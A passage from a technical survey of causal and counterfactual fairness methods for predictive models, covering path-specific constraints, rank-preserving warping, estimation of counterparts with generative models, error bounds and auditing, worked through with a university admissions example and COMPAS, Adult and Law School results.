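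New applicants come from the actual world, where a woman's 55 points reflect the lack of coaching, but the fair model describes a population in which test scores may be distributed differently. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to covariate shift, the problem of applying a model to people unlike those it describes. They criticise an earlier method that repaired the training data but scored new people on their unrepaired records.

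Their solution is to divide the variables in two. W contains those whose distribution is the same in both worlds, such as age. The method uses a new person's actual values for these. For the remaining features, it does not try to work out what values the person would have had in the fair world. It averages over all the values they might have had, weighted by their probabilities there, and returns E*[Y | W], the expected outcome in the fair world given W alone. With one affected feature M, characteristics C that the attribute does not influence, and W = (A, C), the score is

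E*[Y | a, c] = Σ_m E*[Y | a, m, c]·p*(m | a, c).

The university's file contains only sex and a test score. With W = A, the method would average over test scores. Because sex no longer affects the outcome in the fair world, every applicant would get the same prediction, 0.5, whether they scored 40 points or 80.

Coaching may also remain in the nearest fair world. The smallest change that lets 50% of women finish gives more weight to women who finish and less to women who do not, without altering the test scores within either group. The weights on men's records shift in the opposite direction. Coaching can therefore still raise men's test scores in the fair world, as long as other changes offset its effect on the average outcome.

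The features the method must average over depend on how it estimates the unfair effect. Some estimators need models of the outcome and the affected features, while others need models of the affected features and the attribute. W contains only the variables whose models the estimator does not use. A fit that is allowed to change more of these models can stay closer to the data, but it leaves fewer features for prediction. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, measured this trade-off in a simulation with four estimators. The one that used all three models came closest to the data, with a divergence of 0.08, but its mean squared error was 4.87. An estimator that used no model of the affected feature had a divergence of 0.24 and an error of 2.80. Without any constraint, the error was 1.00.

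### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Nabi and Shpitser used the COMPAS data to predict whether Black and White defendants would reoffend within two years. They counted any influence of race through prior convictions as fair and any other influence as direct and unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from White to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. The constraint kept this odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

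Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4% with the constraint, and to 64.0% when race was removed from the model instead. Removing race also eliminates its direct effect, but the constraint is less strict. It limits only the average effect, so the model can still use race to raise some people's scores and lower others'. The loss was also small because the estimator needed only a model of the outcome, so the predictor could use each defendant's actual prior convictions.

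Nabi and Shpitser also approximated Northpointe's risk tool, COMPAS, and estimated a direct odds ratio of 2.1. Because the tool does not use race, any such effect would have to come through inputs other than prior convictions. The simplified causal graph counts all of these other inputs as part of the direct path.

On Adult, the unfair paths were the same as in Chiappa and Gillam's experiment, the direct one and those through marital status. The unfair odds ratio was 3.16 without the constraint, and Nabi and Shpitser again required it to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The constraint lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%, below the about 76% from always predicting a low income. Removing sex from the model kept accuracy at 82% but left the influence through marital status in place.

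Most of the ten-point loss probably comes from averaging. The unconstrained model used marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer. The constrained model used only sex and baseline characteristics such as age and nationality. It discarded education and occupation even though the analysis allowed sex to influence income through them.

The constraint also fails if the estimate of the unfair effect is wrong. In a simulation where the true direct effect was about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used the wrong formula for the outcome. The fitted model appeared to satisfy bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, but an estimator that remains valid when the outcome model is wrong still put the effect at 3.07. They therefore recommend such estimators to anyone who chooses the outcome model for its predictive accuracy.

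### Keeping more of each person's record

Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging discards information specific to each individual. In the example of first-year marks, averaging would give every woman the same prediction, whatever her test score and hours of mathematics.

They also show that constraining the model does not make the recorded features safe to use. Even if the fitted model contains no influence of sex on the test score, a woman's actual hours of mathematics still reflect that influence, because losing ten points led her to take half an hour less. One must therefore either average over her hours or correct them.

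Nabi and Shpitser accept the loss. In their view, an ordinary prediction is discriminatory because it uses all the available information as effectively as possible, so a fair method has to ignore some of it. This justifies discarding the unfair part of a test score but not preparation, and Chiappa and Gillam's method shows that the two can sometimes be separated.

The 2019 paper on optimal training makes two improvements. The first rewrites the outcome model so that the unfair effect appears as a single coefficient. For the first-year marks, the original equation was Y = 10 − 2A + 0.5M + 4L, where M is the test score and L the hours of mathematics, and the unfair effect was −9. The same equation can be written as

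Y = (0.5M + 4L) − (46 − 7A) + (56 − 9A).

The second bracket is the average contribution of M and L when sex acts only along the unfair paths. The third is the average mark under the same condition, so its coefficient on A, −9, is the unfair effect. Replacing this coefficient with zero gives the woman with 55 points and five hours a mark of 64.5, the same mark that Chiappa and Gillam's correction gives. In practice, the method sets the coefficient to zero and refits the others.

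Nabi and colleagues prove that non-linear models can also be rewritten this way, provided the unfair paths include the direct one. Standard software can then fit the model without a difficult constrained optimisation. In their simulation, however, the rewritten model still averaged over the affected feature, so its predictions hardly improved.

The second improvement is to fit past records and new applicants' records together, treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing values. The fit also gives each record its own weight p_i instead of counting all records equally, and requires

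Σ_i p_i·m(x_i) = 0,

where m(x_i) is the direct effect among people with baseline features x_i. The method then uses each new person's full record, but has to be refitted whenever new people arrive. The table shows average results for 5,000 simulated records, 20% of them without outcomes.

| Method | Direct effect in the fitted world | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
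| Nabi and Shpitser's method | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Rewritten outcome model | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| Weighted records | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Both improvements | 0.00 | 1.57 |

The weighted method is almost as accurate as the unconstrained one, which is a reason for suspicion. Suppose the attribute raises the outcome by 3 for half the population and lowers it by 1 for the other half, so the average effect is 1. Giving the second half three times the weight of the first makes the average zero without changing anyone's prediction.

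A short calculation suggests that something similar happened in the simulation. If the attribute were evenly split among people with the same other features, removing an average direct effect of 2.19 from their predictions would add at least 2.19²/4, or about 1.2, to the mean squared error. The weighted method added only 0.17, so the scores of actual people may still contain much of the original effect. The method's direct effect of 0.02 applies to the weighted population.

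The same three researchers had warned about this kind of problem in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019), which extends the fair world from predictions to decisions. Their example is a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide which calls to investigate. They constrain the models of race and of the features it influences, and leave the models of the decisions and their outcomes unconstrained. They prove that the unfair effects then stay at zero whatever decision rule the agency adopts. This guarantee holds only if the agency ignores a new family's actual values for the constrained variables, and they note that methods that use those values typically have no such guarantee.

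The agency can average over these variables or replace them with random draws from the fair world. With a random draw, the university would judge an applicant by somebody else's test score. Requiring fairness also lowered the expected outcome that a rule could achieve in the simulation. The best unrestricted rule found by one learning method had an expected outcome of 7.22, compared with 6.10 for the fair rule and 4.82 for the decisions in the original data.

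### A world where the attribute has no effect

*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) proposes a more thorough change than Nabi and Shpitser's constraint, which limits only an average. In its "fictitious, normatively desired" world, the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features.

The argument starts from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Somebody has to decide in what respect people count as equal for a given purpose. A court deciding whom to release might compare defendants by their chance of reoffending. If society decides that defendants should not bear the consequences of their ethnicity, a fair decision depends only on the chance each would have of reoffending in a world where ethnicity had no such consequences.

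On this view, counterfactual fairness is necessary but not sufficient. A person and their counterpart have the same record in the fictitious world and therefore get the same score. A constant score of 0.5 would also meet that requirement, but it treats unequal people as equals. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that accuracy, measured in the fictitious world, is part of fairness.

They reject path-specific fairness on legal grounds, because many laws forbid disadvantaging people for a protected attribute without distinguishing how the disadvantage arises. Nabi and Shpitser read the law differently, citing a 1996 American appeals court ruling on employment discrimination where the test is what the employer would have done had the employee been of another race and "everything else had been the same". That wording describes only the direct effect. In the university example, the first reading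 rules out the influence of coaching, but Nabi and Shpitser's can allow it.

### Moving records to the same rank

Nobody can collect data from the fictitious world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by "warping" real data. Plečko and Meinshausen's quantile-preserving adaptation, which the university could use to correct new applicants' features, can also produce a training set of this kind by adapting both the features and the outcomes of past students.

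Suppose coaching helps strong candidates more than weak ones. Women's test scores follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and men's have mean 60 and standard deviation 15. A past female student who scored 55 was half a standard deviation above the women's mean, ahead of about 69% of women. A man at the same rank among men has 67.5 points, so her adapted test score is 67.5.

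Her first-year mark was 62. Among women with 55 points, marks have a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 8, so she was again at the 69th percentile. Among men with 67.5 points, marks have a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 6, so the same percentile gives her an adapted mark of 69. The university trains its new model with her record changed to 67.5 points and a mark of 69, and leaves the men's records unchanged.

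Plečko and Meinshausen justify keeping ranks partly on the grounds that, for a single continuous feature, this is the smallest overall change that makes one group's distribution match the other's. Keeping ranks also preserves the order of two people in the same group if they are alike in everything that influences the feature, but otherwise the order can change. In their COMPAS example, with White defendants as the baseline, one 30-year-old man's prior offences fell from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11. The second man also had two juvenile felonies. The adaptation reduced these to zero, then adjusted his adult record to match what the model predicts for someone without them.

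Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, use the same idea with a simpler estimate of the ranks. Their example is credit, with men as the reference group. The method takes these steps to warp the amount a woman has asked to borrow.

1. **Predict.** Fit separate models for women and men that predict the amount from age. For a woman of her age, the prediction might be €2,000.
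2. **Find her rank.** She asked for €2,300, so her residual is €300. Suppose this is higher than the residuals of 70% of women.
3. **Find the matching residual.** Among men, the residual at that rank might be €500.
4. **Add it to the men's prediction.** If the model predicts €2,600 for a man of her age, her warped amount is €3,100.

The method treats savings and the outcome the same way. This is easier than estimating a whole distribution at every age, but it assumes the spread of residuals does not depend on age. For a new applicant, the lender applies the stored models to her features and gives the result to the retrained classifier.

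Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker also see a philosophical advantage in their definition. It changes the features and the outcome, so nobody has to make sense of changing a person's gender. But the calculation still needs an assumption like Plečko and Meinshausen's, that a woman would keep her rank.

They compared the two methods in 1,000 simulations for which they knew the fair world. The table gives the average difference between women's and men's predicted risks. In the second row, gender also influenced age, but the causal graph wrongly left this out.

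| Causal graph | Original data | Residual method | Plečko and Meinshausen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.112 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| One influence missing | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.056 |

With the correct graph, both methods removed the average difference, but the results of Plečko and Meinshausen's method varied about twice as much between simulations. The residual method was also better at identifying the people whom the original data disadvantaged most. It had a built-in advantage because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, while the other method used general-purpose random forests with default settings. Neither method could remove an influence that was missing from its graph.

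### Why training and evaluation should use the same world

Combining corrected features with uncorrected outcomes can bring the unfair influence back. Plečko and Meinshausen show this with a linear model. To illustrate it with the university, suppose that sex affects the test score unfairly and the choice of subject fairly, and that only the test score affects the outcome. The university removes men's advantage from the test scores but trains on the original outcomes. Men's outcomes are then better than their corrected scores would predict, so the model uses choice of subject as a clue to sex. It gives men higher predictions for a choice that has no effect on the outcome. If the university also corrects the outcomes, choice of subject no longer helps the model predict them.

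Bothmann and colleagues go further and argue that training, prediction and evaluation should all take place in the warped world, because features may predict the outcome differently there. Plečko and Meinshausen also allow a classifier trained on the original data.

The two positions are more similar than they seem. When men are the reference group, features relate to the outcome in the warped world as they do among men. An accurate classifier that takes sex as an input has already learned this relation, and the university can use it by entering every applicant as a man. A classifier that does not take sex as an input has learned a blend of the relations for men and women, so correcting its inputs may not be enough.

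*What Is Fairness?* uses COMPAS data to illustrate how much retraining can change predictions. The sensitive attribute was ethnicity, and White defendants were the reference group. For a 63-year-old non-White man, warping reduced 23 prior offences to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 0.83 to 0.30. Across the test set, non-White defendants' predictions fell by 9.2 percentage points on average but rose for 24% of them.

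Some White defendants' predictions changed almost as much. One 55-year-old man with 33 prior offences went from 0.97 to 0.60, although his record had stayed the same. The coefficient on prior offences had dropped from 0.15 to 0.05 in the retrained model. If the warping was accurate, this means prior offences predict reoffending much less strongly among White defendants than in the data as a whole. But errors in the warped records could also have weakened the relation, and the predictions alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

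Test accuracy cannot settle the matter either. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker warn against concluding that one model is better because it is more accurate in the warped world than another is in the real one, since the two models describe different worlds. The warping method also produces the outcomes in the warped test set, so if it assigns a woman the wrong first-year mark, a model can be scored as correct for predicting that wrong mark.

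## Estimating a person's counterfactual features from data

So far, we have assumed the university knows that coaching adds ten points to a test score. A real university would have its applicants' test scores, their sex and the results of past students, but it wouldn't know that a woman who scored 55 would have scored 65 as a man. It would have to estimate her counterpart's features, and errors in that estimate would affect the corrected score.

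### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

- **Level 1** uses only recorded features that the sensitive attribute does not influence. The analyst needs to know which features these are and nothing else about the causal model, but many datasets contain few or none.
- **Level 2** assumes that unobserved background factors help to produce the features, with some randomness. A person's record then gives a probability distribution for their background factors.
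- **Level 3** assumes that each feature is a fixed function of its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function's value from the recorded feature gives the person's error term exactly.

At Level 2, their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each past student, draw several values of the background factors U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that the causal model gives for that student's record.
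2. Copy the student's record once for each draw and add the drawn value to it.
3. Train a predictor on the enlarged dataset, using only U and any features that the attribute does not influence.
4. For a new applicant, average the predictor's output over P(U | x, a).

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from race, sex, admission test score (LSAT) and earlier grade average (GPA). They believed that race and sex influenced both the LSAT and the GPA, so there were no features to use at Level 1.

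Their Level 2 model has a single background factor, knowledge (K), which follows a standard normal distribution. With R for race, S for sex and FYA for the first-year average, the model is

GPA = g₀ + g₁K + g₂R + g₃S + noise

log(expected LSAT) = t₀ + t₁K + t₂R + t₃S

FYA = c₁K + c₂R + c₃S + noise.

The noise terms are normally distributed, and the actual LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution around its expected value. Kusner and colleagues estimate the numbered coefficients from the data.

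The Level 3 model drops K. It predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone, then uses the residuals to predict the first-year grade. The table gives each predictor's root mean squared error on the fifth of students held out for testing.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| Knowledge K (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 |

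Kusner and colleagues attribute the lower error at Level 3 to its stronger assumptions. The residual model also keeps two numbers for each student, whereas the knowledge model reduces GPA and LSAT to one.

### Residuals, ranks and hidden factors

The residual method assumes that the attribute shifts everybody's feature by the same amount, so it gives the woman with 55 points a male counterpart with 65. Plečko and Meinshausen's method keeps ranks instead, and gave her counterpart 67.5 points in the example where men's scores were also more spread out. The university cannot determine from the scores alone which method is right.

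For a single feature, optimal transport also preserves ranks. With several features, a transport map can move whole records at once and needs no causal graph. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) describes FlipTest, an audit tool that approximates such a map with a neural network and lists the people whose predictions change. The map matches the groups' distributions, but being a man would not necessarily have changed a particular woman's record as little as possible.

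*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* matches the scores of equally able people. It assumes the formula for calculating ability from a person's record is already known, so a user still needs one of the other methods to estimate it.

Zuo and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which learn the background factors and the equations together. An encoder network turns a person's features and attribute into a distribution over background factors, and a decoder network turns background factors and an attribute back into features. One can get the male counterpart of the woman with 55 points by encoding her features with the attribute set to female, then decoding the result with it set to male.

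This can go wrong in two ways. If the hidden factor is a copy of her test score, the decoder may return 55 points for a man too, which fails to correct for the coaching. If the hidden factor contains no information about her, the decoder returns an average man with 60 points. Training discourages the first error by keeping the hidden factors close to a fixed distribution, and the second by penalising poor reconstructions, but it does not rule out either.

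Some methods, including Chiappa and Gillam's, add a penalty to keep information about the attribute out of the hidden factors. Kusner and colleagues object to an earlier autoencoder that pushed the hidden factors toward the same distribution for women and men with identical features. That would be a mistake in the university example, because a woman is better prepared than a man with the same test score, even though preparation has the same distribution among all women as among all men.

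### A generator trained against a discriminator

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, learn to convert a person's features directly into their counterfactual features, without estimating the hidden factors. They use a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained on opposing objectives.

Let M be the features that the attribute A influences, such as the test score, and X those that it does not, such as age. The generator G takes a person's X, A and M and returns two versions of M, one for each value of the attribute. One should reproduce the person's actual features, and the other is the estimate for the counterpart. The method then replaces the reproduced version with the actual features. The second network, the discriminator D, receives X and this pair, M̃, and guesses which of the two is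 real. Training solves

min_G max_D E[log D_A(X, M̃)] + α·E[‖M − G_A(X, A, M)‖²].

D_A is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the right answer, and G_A is the generator's version of the person's actual features. The discriminator is trained to raise the first term, and the generator is trained to lower it by producing counterparts that look real. The second term penalises the generator for reproducing the actual features badly, and α is the weight of that penalty.

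If the generator converted every woman's 55 points into 90, the discriminator would distinguish the results from real men's scores, because few men score 90. The generator does best when the scores it produces for male versions of women have the same distribution as the scores of real men with the same X. This is the right target only if, among people with the same X, no hidden factor is related to both sex and test scores.

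Matching distributions still leaves open which woman goes with which man. Ma and colleagues prove that two possibilities remain for a single continuous feature, if it always rises or always falls with one background factor and the generator is smooth. The counterpart has either the same rank or the reverse rank:

m′ = F_{a′}⁻¹(F_a(m)) or m′ = F_{a′}⁻¹(1 − F_a(m)),

where F_a gives the share of group a, among people with the same X, whose feature is at most m. With the wider spread of men's scores, the woman with 55 points becomes a man with 67.5 points or one with 52.5. The generator may settle on either, depending on its starting values and the training procedure. With several features, there are infinitely many possibilities.

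Ma and colleagues therefore train ten generators and protect against the worst of them. They train a predictor h to minimise

prediction loss + λ·max_j E[(h(X, M) − h(X, M̂_j))²],

where M̂_j is generator j's estimate of the counterpart's features and λ sets how much fairness counts. This step needs a new predictor, but a university could also use one of the generators to supply counterparts for the averaging rule.

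Ma and colleagues leave the sensitive attribute out of the predictor's inputs because they believe it could only make the predictor less fair. The car insurance example shows that this is wrong, and the university would have the same problem. If the predictor's only input is the test result, fairness requires equal scores for 55 and 65 points. A woman with 65 points has a counterpart with 75, so 65 and 75 must also get equal scores, and so on. Such a predictor can't be fair if it gives higher scores for better test results, but one that also uses the applicant's sex can subtract ten points from the men's results.

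Ma and colleagues also claim that the mean squared difference between a person's score and their true counterpart's is at most

sup_G R + C·E[‖M′ − M̂′‖²].

R is the penalty without its weight λ, C limits how fast the predictor can change, and M′ and M̂′ are the counterpart's true and estimated features. The proof applies the triangle inequality to squared differences, where it does not hold. For example, two differences of 0.1 can add up to 0.2, whose square is 0.04, but their squares add up to only 0.02. A correct bound replaces R with 2R and C with 2C². It still goes to zero when the penalty and the estimation error do.

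In tests on 101,570 simulated law school applicants, the method beat seven alternatives on a measure that combined accuracy and fairness. The generated features had a normalised squared error of 0.05 in one simulation and 0.08 in another, where leaving a person's features unchanged gives an error of 1.

But these simulations may have been easy. An applicant's test score and grades depended only on residence, race, gender and random noise with a variance of 0.01. If the noise was small relative to the other influences, a generator could do well by returning the average for men of the same race and residence, without learning anything about the individual. Ma and colleagues note that the two possible solutions nearly coincide when this kind of variation is small.

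### Pretrained models

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to avoid specifying a causal model by training on about 1.5 million randomly generated ones. Each was a small neural network with a yes/no sensitive attribute as one of its inputs. The training had three steps for each model.

1. Run the model to produce a dataset with the attribute, some features and an outcome.
2. Cut the attribute's outgoing connections and run the model again with the same background factors, which gives each person a fair outcome.
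3. Show a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, part of the original dataset and train it to predict the fair outcomes of the other people.

FairPFN is trained to predict the outcome in a world where the sensitive attribute has no effect, as in Bothmann and colleagues' fictitious world. It never constructs anyone's counterpart. For a new dataset, the user only has to specify which column is the sensitive attribute.

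Robertson and colleagues interpret the prediction as an average over possible causal models φ:

p(y_fair | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_fair | x, φ)·p(D | φ)·p(φ) dφ.

D is the dataset, p(D | φ) measures how well the causal model φ explains it, and p(φ) is how common that model was in training. The method therefore still makes causal assumptions through the choice of random models used in training. If two models explain the university's data equally well but imply different fair outcomes, p(φ) determines how much each one counts.

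On the Law School and Adult datasets, the attribute's average effect on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. The largest effect for any individual was under 0.05 on Law School but about 0.2 on Adult. FairPFN's predictions differed by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, from the mean of the person's score and their counterpart's score.

FairPFN handles only one yes/no attribute, which no other variable in the causal model may influence. When Robertson and colleagues let other variables influence the attribute, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. On the Law School data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex.

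General-purpose models can also write or draw a counterpart. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* uses a language model to change the sensitive attribute in a person's record, with instructions to alter other features only where there is a plausible causal pathway. The causal assumptions come from what the language model has learned about women and men, which may include stereotypes. The researchers exclude records for which the model produces no valid counterpart, so their results may not represent everyone.

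People can check counterfactual edits to images by looking at them. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness? (2026)* uses text prompts to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. Human annotators then check that the sex has changed and that other attributes, such as blond or grey hair, have not. Nobody could check in the same way what a woman's test score would have been if she had grown up as a man.

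### How estimation errors reach the score

Zhou and colleagues calculate how much unfairness a wrong counterpart can cause when one averages a person's score with the counterpart's. They assume that the counterpart's estimated features are within a distance ε of the true ones and that the classifier is L-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the features by some distance changes the score by at most L times that distance. The total effect of the averaged score is then at most Lε.

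The constant is correct. Let p_a and p_{a′} be the groups' shares of the population. A person with features x gets the score

p_a·f(x, a) + p_{a′}·f(x̂′, a′),

where x̂′ is the estimate of the counterpart's features. The true counterpart, with features x′, gets

p_{a′}·f(x′, a′) + p_a·f(x̂, a),

where x̂ is the estimate made in the opposite direction. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

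p_a·[f(x, a) − f(x̂, a)] + p_{a′}·[f(x̂′, a′) − f(x′, a′)].

Neither bracket can exceed Lε in size, and the two weights add up to 1.

Suppose the university believes coaching adds five points when it really adds ten, so ε = 5. Its classifier's score rises fastest at 0.5, by 0.025 per point, so L = 0.025 and the total effect is at most 0.125. The woman with 55 points gets 0.500, the average of 0.378 and σ(0.5) = 0.622. Her true counterpart has 65 points. The university thinks he would have had 60 as a woman, so he gets 0.616, the average of 0.731 and σ(0) = 0.5. The remaining gap of 0.116 is close to the limit, but only about a third of the original 0.354.

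The bound depends on the largest error for any person, so one badly estimated counterpart can make it useless. For groups of equal size, the same proof works with the average error, which is usually smaller. The Lipschitz assumption also excludes some common classifiers. A decision tree's score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, so a tiny error in the counterpart can change the score a lot. The k-nearest-neighbours predictor in most of Zhou and colleagues' simulations jumps similarly.

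Wrong counterparts also affect accuracy. If the original classifier is as accurate as possible, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best fair score by at most

σ_A²L²ε² + 2σ_A²Lε·D,

where σ_A² is the variance of the attribute and D is the average absolute difference between the groups' expected outcomes at the same level of the background factors. For applicants with preparation of 55, σ_A² = 0.25 and D = 0.354, so the limit is 0.026.

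A mistake in estimating the effect of coaching can make predictions less or more accurate, depending on its direction. If the university thinks coaching is worth 15 points, the woman gets 0.598 and her counterpart 0.500, and the expected squared error rises by 0.020. If it thinks coaching is worth five points, the error falls by 0.017, because the scores of 0.500 and 0.616 are closer to the true rates of 0.378 and 0.731 than the fair score of 0.554 is. An estimate that corrects too little can therefore look better in a test of accuracy.

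For cross-entropy, the limit is also Lε, but L is now the rate at which the input of the logistic function changes. In the university's case, this input rises by 0.1 per point, which gives a limit of 0.5. That is too loose to be much use, since giving everybody a score of 0.5 has a total cross-entropy of only 0.693.

### Training on estimated counterparts

A classifier trained on real applicants may perform badly on estimated counterparts, because a poor generator can produce combinations of features that no real applicant has. Zhou and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual risk minimisation, adds the estimated counterparts to the training data. The classifier f is trained to minimise

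E[ℓ(f(X, A), Y) + ℓ(f(G(X, A, 1 − A), 1 − A), Y)],

where ℓ is the prediction loss and G produces the counterpart's features. (The main text of the paper gives the second classifier input as A, but the proof and the experiments use 1 − A.)

Each counterpart keeps the original person's outcome. If a woman with 55 points did not finish her degree, the university adds a man with 65 points who did not finish either. He might have finished in reality, but a fair score has to be the same for both.

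If the university's counterparts are exact, the training data for men with 65 points contain equal numbers of real men, of whom 73.1% finish, and converted women, of whom 37.8% finish. The best prediction for this mixture is 0.554, which is also the best fair score. Zhou and colleagues prove that their objective has the same solution as the averaging rule if one requires perfect fairness. If the counterparts are exact and the background factors are independent of the attribute, the added records lead to this solution even without that requirement.

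This remedy requires past outcomes and either retraining or fine-tuning, so a lender who has only bought access to a finished model cannot use it.

Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the true counterparts and background factors in their simulations to see how errors affect different methods. When the noise had a mean of zero, fairness and accuracy got worse for every method, but averaging the scores remained the best at all noise levels. A likely reason is that part of the averaged score comes from the person's actual features, which contain no noise, while a predictor that uses only estimated background factors has only noisy inputs.

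When every estimate was off by the same small amount, 0.001, averaging was still the most accurate method, but Kusner and colleagues' approach and Zuo and colleagues' mixed features were fairer. If every estimate of U is too high by the same amount, a person and their counterpart still have the same estimated U and get the same prediction. Averaging can give them different predictions, because the error affects the counterpart's features when scoring the person and the person's features when scoring the counterpart.

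Replacing the k-nearest-neighbours predictor with the exact formula for the best classifier made averaging much less sensitive to noise. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that part of the problem comes from how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

A more realistic test used a variational autoencoder, trained on the Law School data, to generate artificial students along with their exact counterparts. The tested methods had no access to these counterparts and had to estimate their own. Averaging with a predictor trained on estimated counterparts was fairer and more accurate than both Kusner and colleagues' approach and the mixed features, and also improved on plain averaging. The ordinary predictor had the lowest error and the largest total effect. A similar experiment based on the Adult dataset gave the same ranking.

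### Measuring fairness without real counterparts

Since real data never contain a person's counterpart, the result of any fairness test depends on where the counterparts come from.

The weakest test uses the same estimates to correct the scores and to check them. If the university believes coaching adds five points, it compares the woman with 55 points to a man with 60. Both get an averaged score of 0.500, so the measured total effect is zero, although her score differs from her true counterpart's by 0.116. Ma and colleagues measured fairness on the Adult data this way, using their own generated counterparts. Such a test can show that a penalty changed the predictor as intended, but it cannot detect errors in the counterparts.

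They also compared their predictions with actual reoffending in the COMPAS data. Their predictions had a false positive rate of 35.2% for Black defendants, compared with 42.0% for the official COMPAS score. This comparison measures error rates rather than counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true and used it to test the two ordinary law school predictors. They fitted the model to the data, generated students with their actual race and sex, then with altered values, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. The predictor that used every feature was unfair with respect to race but seemed fair with respect to sex, because sex had almost no influence on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. Comparing distributions can miss changes in individual predictions that cancel out.

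Zhou and colleagues' Law School experiment uses artificial people, whose true counterparts are known, so a method's estimates can be checked against them. A method that fails this test probably should not be trusted on real applicants, but passing shows only that it works on data like the simulated data. Zhou and colleagues also made the task easier by choosing a predictor whose structure was close to the simulator's. The two matched less closely in the Adult experiment, where the simulator had an input that the estimator lacked. A harder test would generate the data with a completely different kind of model, such as one in which coaching changes people's ranks.

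Without a causal model, some researchers look for a similar real person instead. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly? (2026)* matches loan applicants with people from the other group who have similar finances, and explicitly does not claim the matches are causal counterfactuals. With this method, the university would match a woman with 55 points to a man with 55 points and miss the effect of coaching.

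The choice of measure also matters. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty (2026)* counts changed decisions instead of averaging differences in scores. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative decision whose counterpart gets a positive one, and the negative switch rate is the reverse. Suppose the university has equal numbers of women and men with preparation of 30, 55 and 80, and admits everyone who scores at least 0.5. Both rates are then one third. Only the applicants with preparation of 55 get a different decision from their counterparts, so the rates don't reflect the differences in score for the other applicants.

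### Auditing a classifier in use

Maughan and colleagues propose a way to check each prediction of a deployed classifier without generating a counterpart. They train a second model, s, to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features. The prediction sensitivity of a record x is

PS(x) = Σ_j |∂s/∂x_j|·|∂f/∂x_j|.

For each feature j, the audit multiplies how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the guess about the attribute by how strongly it would affect the classifier's score, then adds up the products. The sum is large when the classifier relies on the same features that reveal an attribute such as a person's sex. If the sum is far above its usual level, the system can raise an alarm and pass the case to a human. The audit can run without people's attributes once s, the model that guesses the attribute, has been trained on them.

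Maughan and colleagues accept that there will be false alarms, since a feature can be correlated with sex without being influenced by it. The absolute values in the formula cause other false alarms. If s also takes the attribute as an input, the car insurer's fair price will look suspicious, because the absolute values stop the influences of car colour and race from cancelling.

The method can miss unfair predictions even when s captures the correlations with the attribute, contrary to what they argue. If s classifies an applicant as a woman with near certainty, a small change in her features hardly affects its output, and the sensitivity can be close to zero however unfair the prediction is.

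Prediction sensitivity was tested on the Adult and COMPAS datasets by training a second classifier on data in which every person also appeared with the sensitive attribute switched and everything else unchanged. A prediction was treated as unfair if the original and second classifiers disagreed about it. After full training, prediction sensitivity identified these cases with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70 on Adult and 0.75 to 0.76 on COMPAS, where 0.5 would be guessing.

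Even these moderate results are hard to interpret. As Maughan and colleagues point out, the second classifier can still discriminate through features such as occupation, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Two separately trained classifiers are also most likely to disagree about people near the cut-off, where a classifier's score tends to change fastest. Prediction sensitivity would be high for many of these people even if the disagreement had nothing to do with sex or race.

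The calculation needs access to the inner workings of both models. A company can therefore use it to monitor its own classifier, but it is unavailable to a journalist or regulator who can only submit applications and read the scores.

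## When the data do not determine the counterfactual

More data would reduce some errors in an estimated counterpart, but not all, because two causal models can agree on everything observable and still imply different counterparts for the same person.

Suppose the university replaces its test with an interview, and M = 1 means that the applicant passed. The only background factor, U, is the applicant's manner. Half of the women and half of the men are assertive (U = 1), and the rest are gentle (U = 0). The university records sex and interview results but not manner, so it cannot tell which of these models is true:

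- In model 1, M = U. The interviewers pass assertive applicants of either sex.
- In model 2, M = U xor A, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The interviewers pass assertive men and gentle women.

Half of each sex passes in both models. Even an impossible experiment that assigned sex at random would produce the same pass rates.

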